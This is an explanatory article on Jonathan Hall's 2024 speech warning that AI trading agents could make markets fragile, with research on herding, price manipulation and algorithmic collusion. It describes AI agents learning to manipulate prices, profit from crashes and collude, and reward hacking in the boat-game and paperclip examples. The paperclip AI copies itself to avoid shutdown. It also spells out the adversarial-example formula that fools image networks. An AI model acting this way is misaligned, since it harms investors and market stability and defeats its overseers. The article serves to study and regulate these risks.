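# Jonathan Hall's "Monsters in the deep?" warning on AI trading agents

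## Jonathan Hall, the Financial Policy Committee and the ideas behind the speech

*Monsters in the deep?* (2024) is a speech on artificial intelligence and financial markets that Jonathan Hall gave on 7 May 2024 at the University of Exeter Business School. Hall sits on the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England committee that identifies and acts on risks to the whole UK financial system. He argued that deep neural networks, the technology behind large language models, could in theory one day select and execute trading strategies themselves. He called such systems deep trading agents and warned that they could make markets more efficient in good times but also brittle and highly correlated, and that their incentives could drift away from what regulators and the public want. Either problem could make a shock worse. Hall presented the analysis as an extended thought experiment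 and said the views were his own and not necessarily those of the FPC or the Bank. He did not claim that the risks would arise. He was describing possible future systems rather than anything he saw in markets at the time, when he thought trading firms were "rightly cautious".

### Hall and the committee

Hall had a background in trading and philosophy. He studied physics and philosophy at Exeter College, Oxford, according to the college. The Bank of England's *Jonathan Hall* page lists his later jobs at Credit Suisse Financial Products from 1995 to 2003, at Goldman Sachs for ten years, where he became a partner in 2008, and at the investment firm Eisler Capital, where he was a portfolio manager from 2016 to 2018. He finished a doctorate in philosophy of mind at Edinburgh in 2024, the year of the speech.

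Hall observed that brains and neural networks are both opaque, yet people predict one another fairly well because they know how others tend to respond. He calls this pattern the reaction function, meaning how a trader or a model responds to each state of the market. He wants managers and regulators to understand this above all about a trading agent.

His time on the committee is nearly over. The Bank of England's *Jonathan Hall appointed to the Financial Policy Committee* (2020) announced his three-year term from 1 September 2020, and a government notice, *Jonathan Hall reappointed to the Financial Policy Committee* (2023), said his second term would end on 31 August 2026. The Bank's page now lists the end date as 31 December 2026. Financial News' *Chancellor appoints former JPMorgan vice chairman Daniel Pinto to Bank of England's* (2026) reports that the Chancellor has chosen Pinto, a former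 vice chairman of JPMorgan Chase, to take the seat from 4 January 2027, subject to scrutiny by Parliament's Treasury Committee.

The FPC was set up in 2013 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. It has thirteen members: six Bank officials, five outsiders (such as Hall), the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, and a non-voting Treasury representative. It can give binding directions to the FCA and to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. Its primary objective is financial stability. Its secondary objective is to support the government's economic policy, which HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) ties to growth and innovation. The committee therefore could not easily try to keep AI out of markets, and Hall did not suggest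 that it should. He wanted regulators to reduce the downside of AI while enabling its benefits.

Hall said that if the FPC has an enemy, it is "the forces of amplification". Amplification is behaviour inside a market that makes the effect of an outside shock larger. A stable system absorbs shocks, but amplification can make an unstable one collapse. The emphasis makes sense for a committee that cannot prevent wars or failed harvests but can influence how much borrowing and spare capital the financial system has when a shock arrives. Hall said amplification can be fought at source, for example by requiring more capital, or once it has begun, as in the autumn of 2022. The Bank then bought government bonds because falling prices were forcing pension funds' investment vehicles to sell, which pushed prices down further.

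Market stress of this kind can occur without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cites market intelligence that hedge funds contributed to a rise in French government bond yields by cutting their borrowing, though little of the stress spread to other markets. Hall asked whether deep trading agents would add a new source of such stress.

### Two ways for a model to go wrong

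An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a weight, and training adjusts these weights. A network with more than three layers is usually called a deep neural network. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that Hall used as his example, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. The output can be information, such as a label for a picture, or an action, which for a trading system would be an order that another party can trade against.

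Two kinds of training matter for the speech. In supervised learning, a network makes predictions and training reduces the gap between these and the true values, which produces a simulation of some part of the world. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a score and adjusts to earn higher scores. The measure it learns to maximise is called the reward function. Supervised learning alone could produce a price forecaster, while a trader that has to manage positions and losses fits more naturally into reinforcement learning.

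Hall divided the faults of deep learning into model failure, where the model does not do what it was asked to do, and model misspecification, where it does what it was asked but the request was a mistake. He took one well-known example of each from the AI literature.

The example of model failure is a photograph of a panda. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), started with a network that labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then altered the pixels according to this formula:

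x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and J the measure of error used in training. Training changes the weights to make J smaller, whereas the attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to make J larger. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the error. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so every value moves by the same tiny amount ε, which was 0.007 in the panda case. A person sees no difference between the two pictures, but the network labelled the new one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

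Such a small change can fool the network because it is spread over a hundred thousand or more pixel values. Each shift is negligible, but they all push the network's output in the same direction, so their effects add up. Hall emphasized the network's confidence in its wrong answer. He said that if it had been shown the altered panda and a real photograph of a gibbon and asked which was the gibbon, it would have chosen the panda.

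In the market version, a tiny change in prices flips a trading agent's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". Hall thought this could happen through bad luck or deliberate attack. He also pointed out that the error would be harder to recognise than the network's mistake about the panda, because people can't check a pattern of prices just by looking at it. A manager watching the signal flip would struggle to tell a model error from real information that only the model had picked up.

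The panda example is better evidence for the risk of a deliberate attack than for the risk of bad luck, because the formula uses the network's gradient to make every change in the worst direction, while random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. An attacker in a market would also have to move prices by trading, which costs money, and would need some knowledge of the target model or a similar one. The general lesson that a network can be very confident and wrong on inputs close to those it handles correctly applies more readily to markets. Hall also noted that developers who can generate such examples can improve the network's performance by training it on them.

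Hall used the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, to explain misspecification. A factory owner asks a superintelligent AI to maximise the production of paperclips. Output rises and the owner is delighted, but the AI then improves its own intelligence, copies itself so that nobody can switch it off, and eventually uses everything there is, including the owner, to make paperclips. It does all this without malfunctioning. The story illustrates the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, so an extremely capable system can have a very narrow aim.

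Hall's point rests on Goodhart's law, not on the prospect of a trading system consuming the universe. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it to control something. A measure that tracks a goal well under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it when a capable system optimizes for the measure. Hall's small-scale example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI seeking points can circle endlessly collecting bonuses instead of racing.

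One response is to use reinforcement learning from human feedback instead of writing the reward by hand. People compare pairs of outputs, and the system infers what they prefer. Hall credited the method with much of the success of recent language models, but he saw a drawback for trading: the resulting reward function is unknown, so a manager could not inspect it to determine the agent's objective.

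### Whose goals?

Alignment means that an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it, or the public, want. In trading, those groups want different things. A firm wants a return on its capital within limits on risk, while the public wants a stable market with reliable prices. An agent that misreads prices and loses money fails its owner. An agent can also serve its owner very well while working against the public, for example by making large profits from selling into a panic.

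The paperclip story only partly fits this second case. The factory owner is one of the victims and would have preferred to specify a better goal, but a trading firm might get exactly what it asked for while other investors and borrowers are harmed. Whether the firm's request was a mistake then depends on whose interests one considers.

Hall said that trading firms share many of the regulators' worries, because an erratic model is bad for performance. That gives good reason to expect firms to work hard on model failure without much prompting, but much less reason to expect them to remove behaviour that is harmful and profitable. Hall accepted that human traders already have an incentive to profit from disorder, and that the FCA deals with this through its market abuse rules. A learning agent complicates matters because it could learn to profit from disorder without anyone at the firm intending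 it or knowing about it.

### The market as an information processor, and Val and Flo

The traditional reply to the worry about private profit is that markets turn it into a public good. Hall explained how by describing a financial market as an information processing system, much like a neural network. The inputs are all the facts that bear on asset prices. Traders process these facts, each seeking only their own return, and the output is a set of prices at which people can trade. Investors use those prices to pass risk to one another, and companies and households use them as information for their decisions. Hall considered a price fair if it appropriately reflects all available information. The efficient market hypothesis is the theory that self-interested trading produces fair or roughly fair prices.

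Hall gave two reasons for the "roughly", and each supports a style of trading. The first is that markets miss or underweight some information about economic fundamentals. Value traders exploit this by trading on the gap between an asset's price and what its fundamentals imply. The second is that market participants act under constraints, such as stop-loss limits that force them to sell after a certain loss, or mandates that restrict what they may hold. These constraints create buying and selling that has little to do with value, which flow-analysis traders exploit by predicting what others will buy or sell.

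Suppose a bond trades at 95 but fundamentals imply a price of 100. A value trader buys it, which helps to lift the price towards fair value. A flow-analysis trader who expects a large fund to hit its stop-loss limit sells at 95, hoping to buy the bond back at 90, and this sale pushes the price further from fair value. Flow analysis can also move the price towards fair value, as when a trader predicts that others will buy a cheap bond, but its profits do not depend on which way the price moves relative to fair value.

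Hall imagined two deep trading agents, a value trader called "Val" and a flow-analysis trader called "Flo". Val would learn from all historic prices and all readable data on fundamentals, at first through supervised learning, until it was in effect a simulation of the market. Its makers would then add risk measures and stop-loss limits, and might refine its goals with human feedback. Flo would learn by reinforcement in an environment where other agents also act and learn. Hall acknowledged that real trading mixes the two styles, but separating them is useful because they raise different concerns. Val profits by correcting prices, so its private goal mostly matches the public one. The danger is that it errs, or that many agents like it hold the same positions. Flo profits by anticipating other traders, so it may have a motive to amplify a shock. It may also have a motive to collude, as simulated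 traders did in one experiment.

### How close such agents are

Parts of Flo existed in 2024. High-frequency trading programs already tried to predict other participants' orders, some by analysing the order queue and others by submitting small orders and observing the response. Historically, these programs had not relied on deep learning. As for Val, Hall understood that firms were using deep learning to look for new trading signals, which they then put into simpler and more predictable algorithms.

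He also cited a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM of proprietary traders, firms that trade with their own money. Most of the machine learning they used was linear and logistic regression, older statistical methods that combine inputs in a weighted sum. Machine learning was common among the firms, and the inputs were things like recent trends, volatility and the balance of waiting orders. None of the firms' models used fundamental information, which Val would rely on entirely. Most respondents did think reinforcement learning might prove promising.

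Broader surveys show AI spreading quickly through British finance, though they cover trading in less detail. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022, and that foundation models (large, general-purpose models) made up 17% of uses. The next edition, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published that October, put adoption at 86% and found that autonomous trading and execution were still limited, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

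The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, relayed figures on AI agents' autonomy from a Financial Times report of 13 November. About 80% of responding firms had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades on its own.

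About 100 firms completed the survey in full, and they reported on themselves. The number of firms is also an imperfect measure of the risk Hall described, since a few large traders could affect a market more than dozens of small ones. And "agent" now often means a language model that carries out office tasks, not a network that has learned to trade by trial and error. Even so, the gap between 80% and 2% is wide enough to suggest that Hall's description of a cautious industry was still accurate two and a half years later.

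Traders seem to agree. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that traders expected the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. People in cryptocurrency, where bots already trade on exchanges, have the opposite interest. The chief executive of the analytics company Nansen told Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028.

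Despite present caution, the Bank of England expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced systems, according to its 2026 reply to the Treasury Committee's inquiry into AI in finance. The FPC has asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall repeated his warning in November 2026 and added that the agents could threaten the supply of liquidity, the ease with which investors can buy and sell.

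## How trading agents could make markets fragile and shocks worse

In Hall's thought experiment, Val, the value trader, could accidentally amplify a shock if many agents like it had to sell at the same time, and Flo, the flow-analysis trader, could amplify one for profit.

### How success could make a market fragile

Val's story begins with a long stable period in which it takes in more data than human traders and adjusts faster. It earns more than they do, so investors move capital to it and the humans gradually leave the market. Hall called this process autocatalytic because each step encourages the next. He had seen it happen in high-speed trading. Early in his career, he would set up several possible trades before the release of US employment figures, then rush to execute whichever fitted the news. He said nobody sensible now expects to make money that way by hand.

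Up to this point the public benefits, because prices reflect more information. But Hall worried that an efficient system can lack resilience. He drew on the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz, who measures a system's health by both its efficiency and its resilience, which depends on reserves and redundancy. Natural ecosystems cluster in a "window of viability" where the two are balanced. In a market, the reserves would be spare capital and traders with different opinions who are willing to buy when others sell. The analogy illustrates the trade-off, but a regulator cannot use it to find a market's safe range. Hall asked whether AI might make markets more efficient without making them less resilient. He doubted it, partly because neural networks can make confident mistakes, as with the panda, and partly because crowded strategies need more leverage, or borrowed money.

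If competition from similar agents reduces the return on a trade, a firm needs more leverage to maintain its profits, which makes it more fragile. Suppose a trade returns 1% and a firm wants to earn 20% on its capital. Ignoring borrowing costs, it needs positions worth 20 times its capital. If the return falls to 0.5%, it needs 40 times. A 1% loss on the positions then costs the firm 40% of its capital instead of 20%, and a loss of 2.5%, rather than 5%, wipes it out.

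This assumes that the firm will not settle for a lower return and that somebody will lend it the money. But firms can hand capital back to investors, and lenders and regulators can limit borrowing, so this is probably the easiest step for the authorities to prevent.

Hall recognised the pattern from the 1990s. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders, was so successful that banks and other funds hired mathematicians to trade in a similar way. Hall, a physicist with no experience of finance, thinks this is probably why he got a job. The Asian crisis of 1997 and the Russian crisis of 1998 ended the boom. LTCM almost collapsed, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. The episode is good evidence that crowding and leverage are dangerous even when clever people are in charge, but LTCM didn't use AI, so it isn't evidence that AI makes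 them more likely.

LTCM's risk calculations had also left out earlier periods of high volatility, such as 1987. Val could have a similar problem if its training data came mostly from calm years. Its managers could keep training it on new data, but a neural network may then overwrite what it learned before, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Training an agent through ten quiet years might erase what it learned from the last crisis, but without that training it might not cope with the next one. Hall thought in 2024 that people handled this trade-off better than neural networks did.

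### Would the agents behave alike?

One fragile agent is mainly a problem for its owner. The threat to the whole market depends on many agents making the same move at once, and Hall accepted that this might not happen. Agents with different data, settings and time horizons could be as diverse as the people they replaced, and AI might even make markets more diverse at first.

Over the medium term, though, he expected trading models to converge. Once firms agree on how best to build them, and the models can take in almost all readable data, nobody has a financial reason to back an alternative. On this view, human traders' limits are useful. Because no trader can know everything, they know different things, which makes the market as a whole wiser and more resilient than any one of them.

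Hall called this an intuition, and there are reasons to doubt it. A crowded strategy earns less, so firms should have an incentive to find different ones. Hall also noted that AI greatly increases the amount of data, so models may never catch up with all of it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), which sets out the FPC's view of AI, found that high-speed trading firms and quantitative hedge funds mostly built their models in-house. Their experiments suggested that no single technique was generally better than the others, or even better than older strategies.

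The committee nevertheless took up Hall's concern and cited his speech. It warned that firms could end up with correlated positions because they use the same few models or data sets, or because their designs converge. If those firms had also borrowed heavily, a shock could force them all to sell together. But the committee also said that AI could improve risk management, so that price moves surprise fewer firms, and that investment managers could use it to offer more customised portfolios, which would reduce correlation.

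Researchers have since tested whether AI traders behave alike, mostly using large language models, which are easier to obtain than the purpose-built agents Hall had in mind. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and fair value, then measured how similar the remainder was across models. More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This evidence is limited because seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them.

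The similarity matters because of how errors add up. If N agents each have leftover behaviour with variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average behaviour is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as more agents join, because their independent quirks cancel out, but adding more agents of the same kind doesn't reduce the second part. In the experiment, the second part was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021).

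Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every agent a stream of commentary claiming that the fair-value signal was 25–30% too high. This time the agents made pricing worse. When they had replaced all the random traders, the average error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

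This is close to Hall's prediction that agreement improves prices when the shared information is good and magnifies mistakes when it is bad. But the test was harsh, because the commentary was unanimous and continuous and included instructions to trade on the lower estimate. The agents were also compared with random traders, who ignore news, so the result cannot show that AI would do worse than people who read the same misleading commentary. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) compared language models with humans in a classic trading experiment. The models varied less in strategy, as Hall would expect, but they did not reliably produce the large bubbles that human traders do.

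Agents can also sell together without agreeing about anything if many of them have similar stop-loss limits. A small fall in price triggers some sales, which lower the price and trigger more. Hall pointed to flash crashes, in which high-frequency firms create a self-reinforcing wave of selling. Ross and colleagues note that the 2010 flash crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. Hall feared that the same behaviour could spread to algorithms with much larger positions.

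A simulation in Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) suggests that these shared rules may matter more than shared models. Kohli modelled AI agents that manage savings for ordinary investors and trade 20 shares, with underlying price movements drawn from real returns between 1990 and 2022. Some agents sold when volatility rose, and some halved their risky holdings after a client had lost more than 15%. Kohli compared these always-on agents with a traditional automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on a staggered schedule. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the market fall caused by the advisers' own trading was 1.47 to 1.90 times larger with the always-on agents.

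Spreading clients across more AI providers changed that measure by only 0.2%. Varying the settings of the selling rules, spreading trades over several days, and adding a brake on participation together reduced it by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Kohli also replayed the 2020 crash and estimated that agents with 10% of the market would have deepened it by about 8.6 percentage points.

The two simulations seem to disagree about whether shared opinions are dangerous, but much of the difference comes from the number of assets. In a market with one asset, agents that all become pessimistic can only sell it. Kohli's agents could move money between shares, so a common opinion mostly crowded them into particular shares rather than moving the overall market. The design may have contributed to this result, because it tied each client to a fixed proportion of shares and let opinions cause only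 small departures from it. A fund that could move entirely into cash might behave more like the agents in the one-asset market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, describes such simulations mainly as a way to generate hypotheses, and the percentages here seem best read that way. The mechanism itself has stronger support from October 1987, when, as Kohli recounts, investors had $60–90 billion under portfolio-insurance formulas that sold shares as prices fell.

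### How an agent could profit from a crash

Flo could exploit a market full of leveraged agents with predictable selling rules. Hall argued that it could learn to benefit from sudden shifts in supply and demand, and then to make them larger or more likely. During training, Flo sells in many situations, occasionally just before other traders hit their loss limits. The price drops, Flo earns a high score, and training makes it more likely to sell in similar conditions. Such conditions are rare, so its managers might see nothing unusual until a real shock arrived.

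For example, suppose an asset trades at 99, and buying or selling 100 units moves the price by 4. Flo sells 100 units at an average of 97, pushing the price down to 95. The fall triggers other traders' stop-loss limits, and their forced sales take the price to 88. Flo then buys back its 100 units at an average of 90, pushing the price up to 92. It makes 7 per unit, or 700 in total.

Without the forced sales, Flo would have to start buying back at 95. Its purchases would lift the price to 99, so it would pay an average of 97 and break even before trading costs. Its profit of 7 per unit equals the amount by which the other traders' sales lowered the price.

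Brunnermeier and Pedersen had worked out the theory long before Hall's speech. Their 2005 paper, *Predatory Trading*, models a market in which one large trader has to sell and others know it. The others sell too, then buy back more cheaply once the distressed trader has finished. In their numerical example, two traders hold 8 shares each and the price is 116. One gets into trouble and sells everything. The other, the predator, sells its 8 shares at the same time, and the price falls to 100. The predator then buys 10 shares and the price recovers to 110. If the predator had kept its shares, the price would have fallen only to 108. Predation doubles the fall and costs the distressed trader 32, which the predator gains.

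The theory also covers Hall's more alarming suggestion, that an agent might cause the distress itself. If traders must sell everything once their wealth drops below some threshold, predators can force a sale by a trader who would otherwise have survived. That sale may then bring down other traders.

But this mechanism requires an illiquid market and a forced seller whose position is large relative to what other traders can buy. It is also strongest with few predators. When there are several, each tries to buy back before the others, so they stop selling earlier and the price overshoots less. The overshoot approaches zero as their number grows. If the healthy traders have enough idle capital, they buy from the start and there is no predation. With two predators and one distressed seller, for example, predation occurs only if the traders had already filled at least half of their position limits.

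A market with hundreds of competing Flos might therefore be safer than one with two or three, provided they did not collude. Brunnermeier and Pedersen found that colluding predators would act much like a single predator.

There is some anecdotal evidence that human traders already do this. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite a Business Week report that Goldman Sachs and other firms that traded with LTCM sold the same assets as the fund in 1998. They also quote the official report on the 1987 crash, which describes aggressive institutions selling shares because they expected the portfolio insurers to sell more. Both of Hall's routes may therefore have operated in the same crises, with some traders selling because they had to and others because they expected those sales.

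### Can an agent discover this by itself?

Recent experiments have tested whether a learning agent can find profitable manipulation without being told to look for it. In the example with Flo, buying and selling moved the price equally, so Flo could not profit from its own trades. That changes if large trades move the price less per unit than small ones. Under a square-root rule, four separate purchases of one unit raise the price by 1 each, or 4 in total, while a single sale of four units lowers it by only 2. In theory, a trader can then push the price up cheaply and sell before it comes down.

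In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) put one neural network in a simulated market with 20,000 traders who follow recent price trends. They scored it only on its final return after 2,000 trading days. The network learned to buy for about 26 days, push the price up for 38, sell gradually for 130, then wait and start again. It made a profit in all 20 test runs, with an average return of 37.7% and a best of 51%. In a simplified mathematical version of the market, the cycle continued without the trend-followers but disappeared when price impact was proportional to trade size.

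Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, required their agent to begin and end with no holdings, so it could not profit simply because the asset rose in value. At intermediate volatility, the agent found profitable manipulation and did better than a rival method that used the correct equations but had to estimate their parameters from data. At low volatility, the rival method did better. At high volatility, neither found profitable manipulation, because random price movements obscured the effect of the trades.

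Together these studies are good evidence that an agent could manipulate a market without a malicious programmer, but much weaker evidence that manipulation would be profitable in a real market. An average return of 37.7% over 2,000 trading days is only about 4% a year. Tsaknaki and colleagues used an exponent of 0.1 for price impact instead of the 0.5 in a square-root rule, which makes manipulation considerably easier. Both models also apply the impact rule to each period's trades separately. Kohli's simulation applies it to the accumulated orders that the market has yet to absorb, which should remove much of the advantage of splitting a trade.

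The high-volatility result also complicates Hall's story, in which Flo is most dangerous in a crisis, because that is when an agent would find it hardest to learn how its own trades move the price. It would probably have to learn the behaviour beforehand, in calmer markets or in a simulator. Neither experiment included traders with loss limits, so neither tested the forced selling that Hall's story depends on.

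### The Bank's own research

The FPC took the risk from agents like Flo seriously, as well as the risk from agents like Val. Its April 2025 report warned that advanced models might learn that market stress raises their profits and then act to make it more likely. This gave Hall's idea official standing, but the committee presented it as a possible future scenario and did not estimate its probability.

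The Bank is now running its own simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that they would focus on herding, in which many traders make the same move at once. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, explained why in her June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from what their owners or the public intended.

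The Bank's partners are Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched in June, will place language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will study how the agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. According to a project poster, they will also examine amplification under stress and test ways to change the agents' behaviour. The BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report.

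Logos should provide better evidence on whether agents built on similar models herd. It looks less suited to testing Hall's fear about Flo. Flo would learn that crashes are profitable by being trained to maximise trading profit, and the published design does not mention training agents this way.

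## How trading agents could learn to collude

Even without a crisis, Flo, the flow-analysis trader, could profit at other investors' expense by holding back from competing with similar agents. Hall thought that such agents would do this without being instructed to, because cooperation is often the most profitable strategy when the same traders meet repeatedly. He based this argument on game theory and supported it with simulations.

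### Why self-interested agents may cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player gets more by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and get 1.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each player cooperates until the other betrays, then betrays forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one point that arrives next round. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Betraying brings 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if:

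3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A player who values points in the next round at least half as much as points in this one has no reason to betray.

In a footnote, Hall wrote that cooperation is better unless the discount factor is "very high". That fits a discount rate, which measures how heavily a player discounts the future, but in standard notation a high discount factor means patience, which favours cooperation. The slip does not damage his argument, but there is a more serious gap. The theory shows that cooperation can last, not that it will start, since two patient players who expect betrayal will still betray each other.

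Trading can have the same structure. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth 12 more than its current price, each unit they buy raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys 4 units and makes 16. If both hold back and buy 3, each makes 18. But if only one holds back, the other can buy 4.5 units and make 20.25, while the one who held back makes 13.5. If any such deviation leads both to compete in every later round, neither gains by deviating as long as δ is at least (20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 16), or about 0.53.

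### The experiment behind the claim

Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether learning algorithms would find this restraint by themselves in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Hall cited a 2024 version of the paper. In the July 2025 version, two speculators trade a new short-lived asset each period, such as an option about to expire, and know exactly what it will pay. They trade alongside a noise trader, who places random orders, and investors who ignore news and buy when the price is below its usual level. A market maker sees only the total of the speculators' and noise trader's orders and sets a price, weighing the cost of holding inventory against the risk of mispricing the asset.

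Each speculator uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated values. For every situation s and possible order x, the table holds an estimate Q(s, x) of the long-run profit. After each trade, the algorithm updates one entry:

Q(s, x) ← (1 − α)Q(s, x) + α[π + ρ max Q(s′, x′)]

Here π is the profit from the trade, s′ is the next situation, and the last term is the highest value in the table for that situation. The discount factor ρ is 0.95, well above the threshold in the example. The learning rate α is 0.01, so each result moves the estimate only slightly. The algorithm's inputs are the previous period's price and asset value, and the current asset value. It starts by trying orders at random and gradually settles on those with the highest estimates.

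The researchers measured collusion on a scale from competition to a perfect cartel, in which the speculators act as one:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

With little noise, Δ averaged about 0.75 across 1,000 simulations. Hall described profits in some environments as almost equivalent to those of a full cartel. But the simulated speculators made only about 10% more than they would have by competing, because two traders have little to gain from a cartel in this kind of market. In the example above, a cartel raises their profits from 16 to 18, or 12.5%.

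### Punishment in quiet markets, caution in noisy ones

In quiet markets, the algorithms learned a price-trigger strategy. When the last price had moved too far given the asset's value, someone had probably traded aggressively, and both algorithms responded by trading aggressively too. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected orders. An order equal to about 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade brought no response on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all brought similarly strong retaliation, which was much weaker one period later. When the researchers hid the last price from the algorithms, Δ fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the extra profit depended on monitoring prices and punishing aggressive trading.

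The algorithms found this strategy by trial and error, not by reasoning. Early in training, aggressive orders did well against an opponent still trading at random. Once both algorithms traded aggressively, profits fell, and the algorithms lowered their estimates of what those orders would earn. Through occasional experiments, they then learned that cautious orders did better after a moderate price move, and each cautious trade made another moderate price move more likely.

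In noisy markets, the speculators still made extra profits, but because of a mistake in how they learned. Suppose an algorithm places a large order and the noise trader happens to buy at the same time. The price jumps, the algorithm loses heavily, and it lowers its estimate of the order's value and stops using it. After a lucky result, the algorithm overrates the order, but it then repeats the order and corrects the estimate. Bad luck therefore distorts the estimates for longer than good luck does, especially for aggressive orders, which are more exposed to noise. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity".

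Hall said that both strategies were a natural result of maximising profit in a repeated game, but this fits only the quiet market. In the noisy market, a speculator could earn more by trading more aggressively, and its rival would not respond. Changing the discount factor also made little difference there, as expected if no threat was holding the speculators back.

Either route harms the market. More collusion meant lower liquidity, less informative prices and more mispricing. In the example with two traders, competition moves the price two-thirds of the way to the asset's true value, while a cartel moves it only halfway. In the quiet simulated market, the investors who ignored news lost about 108 per period to the two speculators. They would have lost about 98 under competition, so most of their loss came from trading against better-informed speculators rather than from collusion.

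The effect on financial stability is less clear. Illiquid markets absorb shocks badly, but over-cautious agents may be slower to attack a currency. In conference slides discussing the paper, Yang (2025) described separate simulations in which Q-learning speculators attacked less often and so avoided some crises.

### From simple learners to deep trading agents

The speculators in this study are much simpler than Flo. They use a table of 3,100 possible situations, with 15 possible orders for each, rather than a neural network. Training took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. If each period lasted one second, that would be between three and 8,500 years of New York stock-market trading.

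Yang asked whether anyone would really train a trading algorithm for so long, whether there would be enough data, and what would happen as market conditions varied. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train such systems in simulated markets, which partly answers the first two questions. But their speculators learned together, in the market where they would later trade. Rival firms would normally train their agents separately, and an agent might not learn to cooperate with a rival it had never encountered. The simulated market also followed the same rules throughout, so the study did not test changing conditions.

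Collusion persisted when the learning and exploration rates changed, when the speculators learned at different speeds, and when the market maker also used Q-learning. Giving the speculators longer histories strengthened the price-trigger strategy. As the number of speculators rose from two to nine, collusion weakened and prices became more informative, although in quiet markets collusion began to weaken only at four speculators. Regulators should therefore worry most about collusion in markets that a few firms dominate.

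Critics disagree about whether to call any of this collusion. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected that people cannot have a secret agreement without an agreement. Dou and colleagues avoid this problem by defining collusion as behaviour in which traders earn more than they would by competing, and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. This definition includes even the over-pruning mistake.

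Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, proposed a stricter test. They copied a running simulation, made one agent deviate from its learned strategy in the copy, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. If the rival does not punish the deviation, the agents are not enforcing a cartel. Their Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel order sizes, yet the rival never reacted and deviating was profitable. Traders that considered only the current period, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, restricted their orders even more. When the researchers also updated the estimates for orders the algorithm had not chosen, the bias toward smaller orders disappeared.

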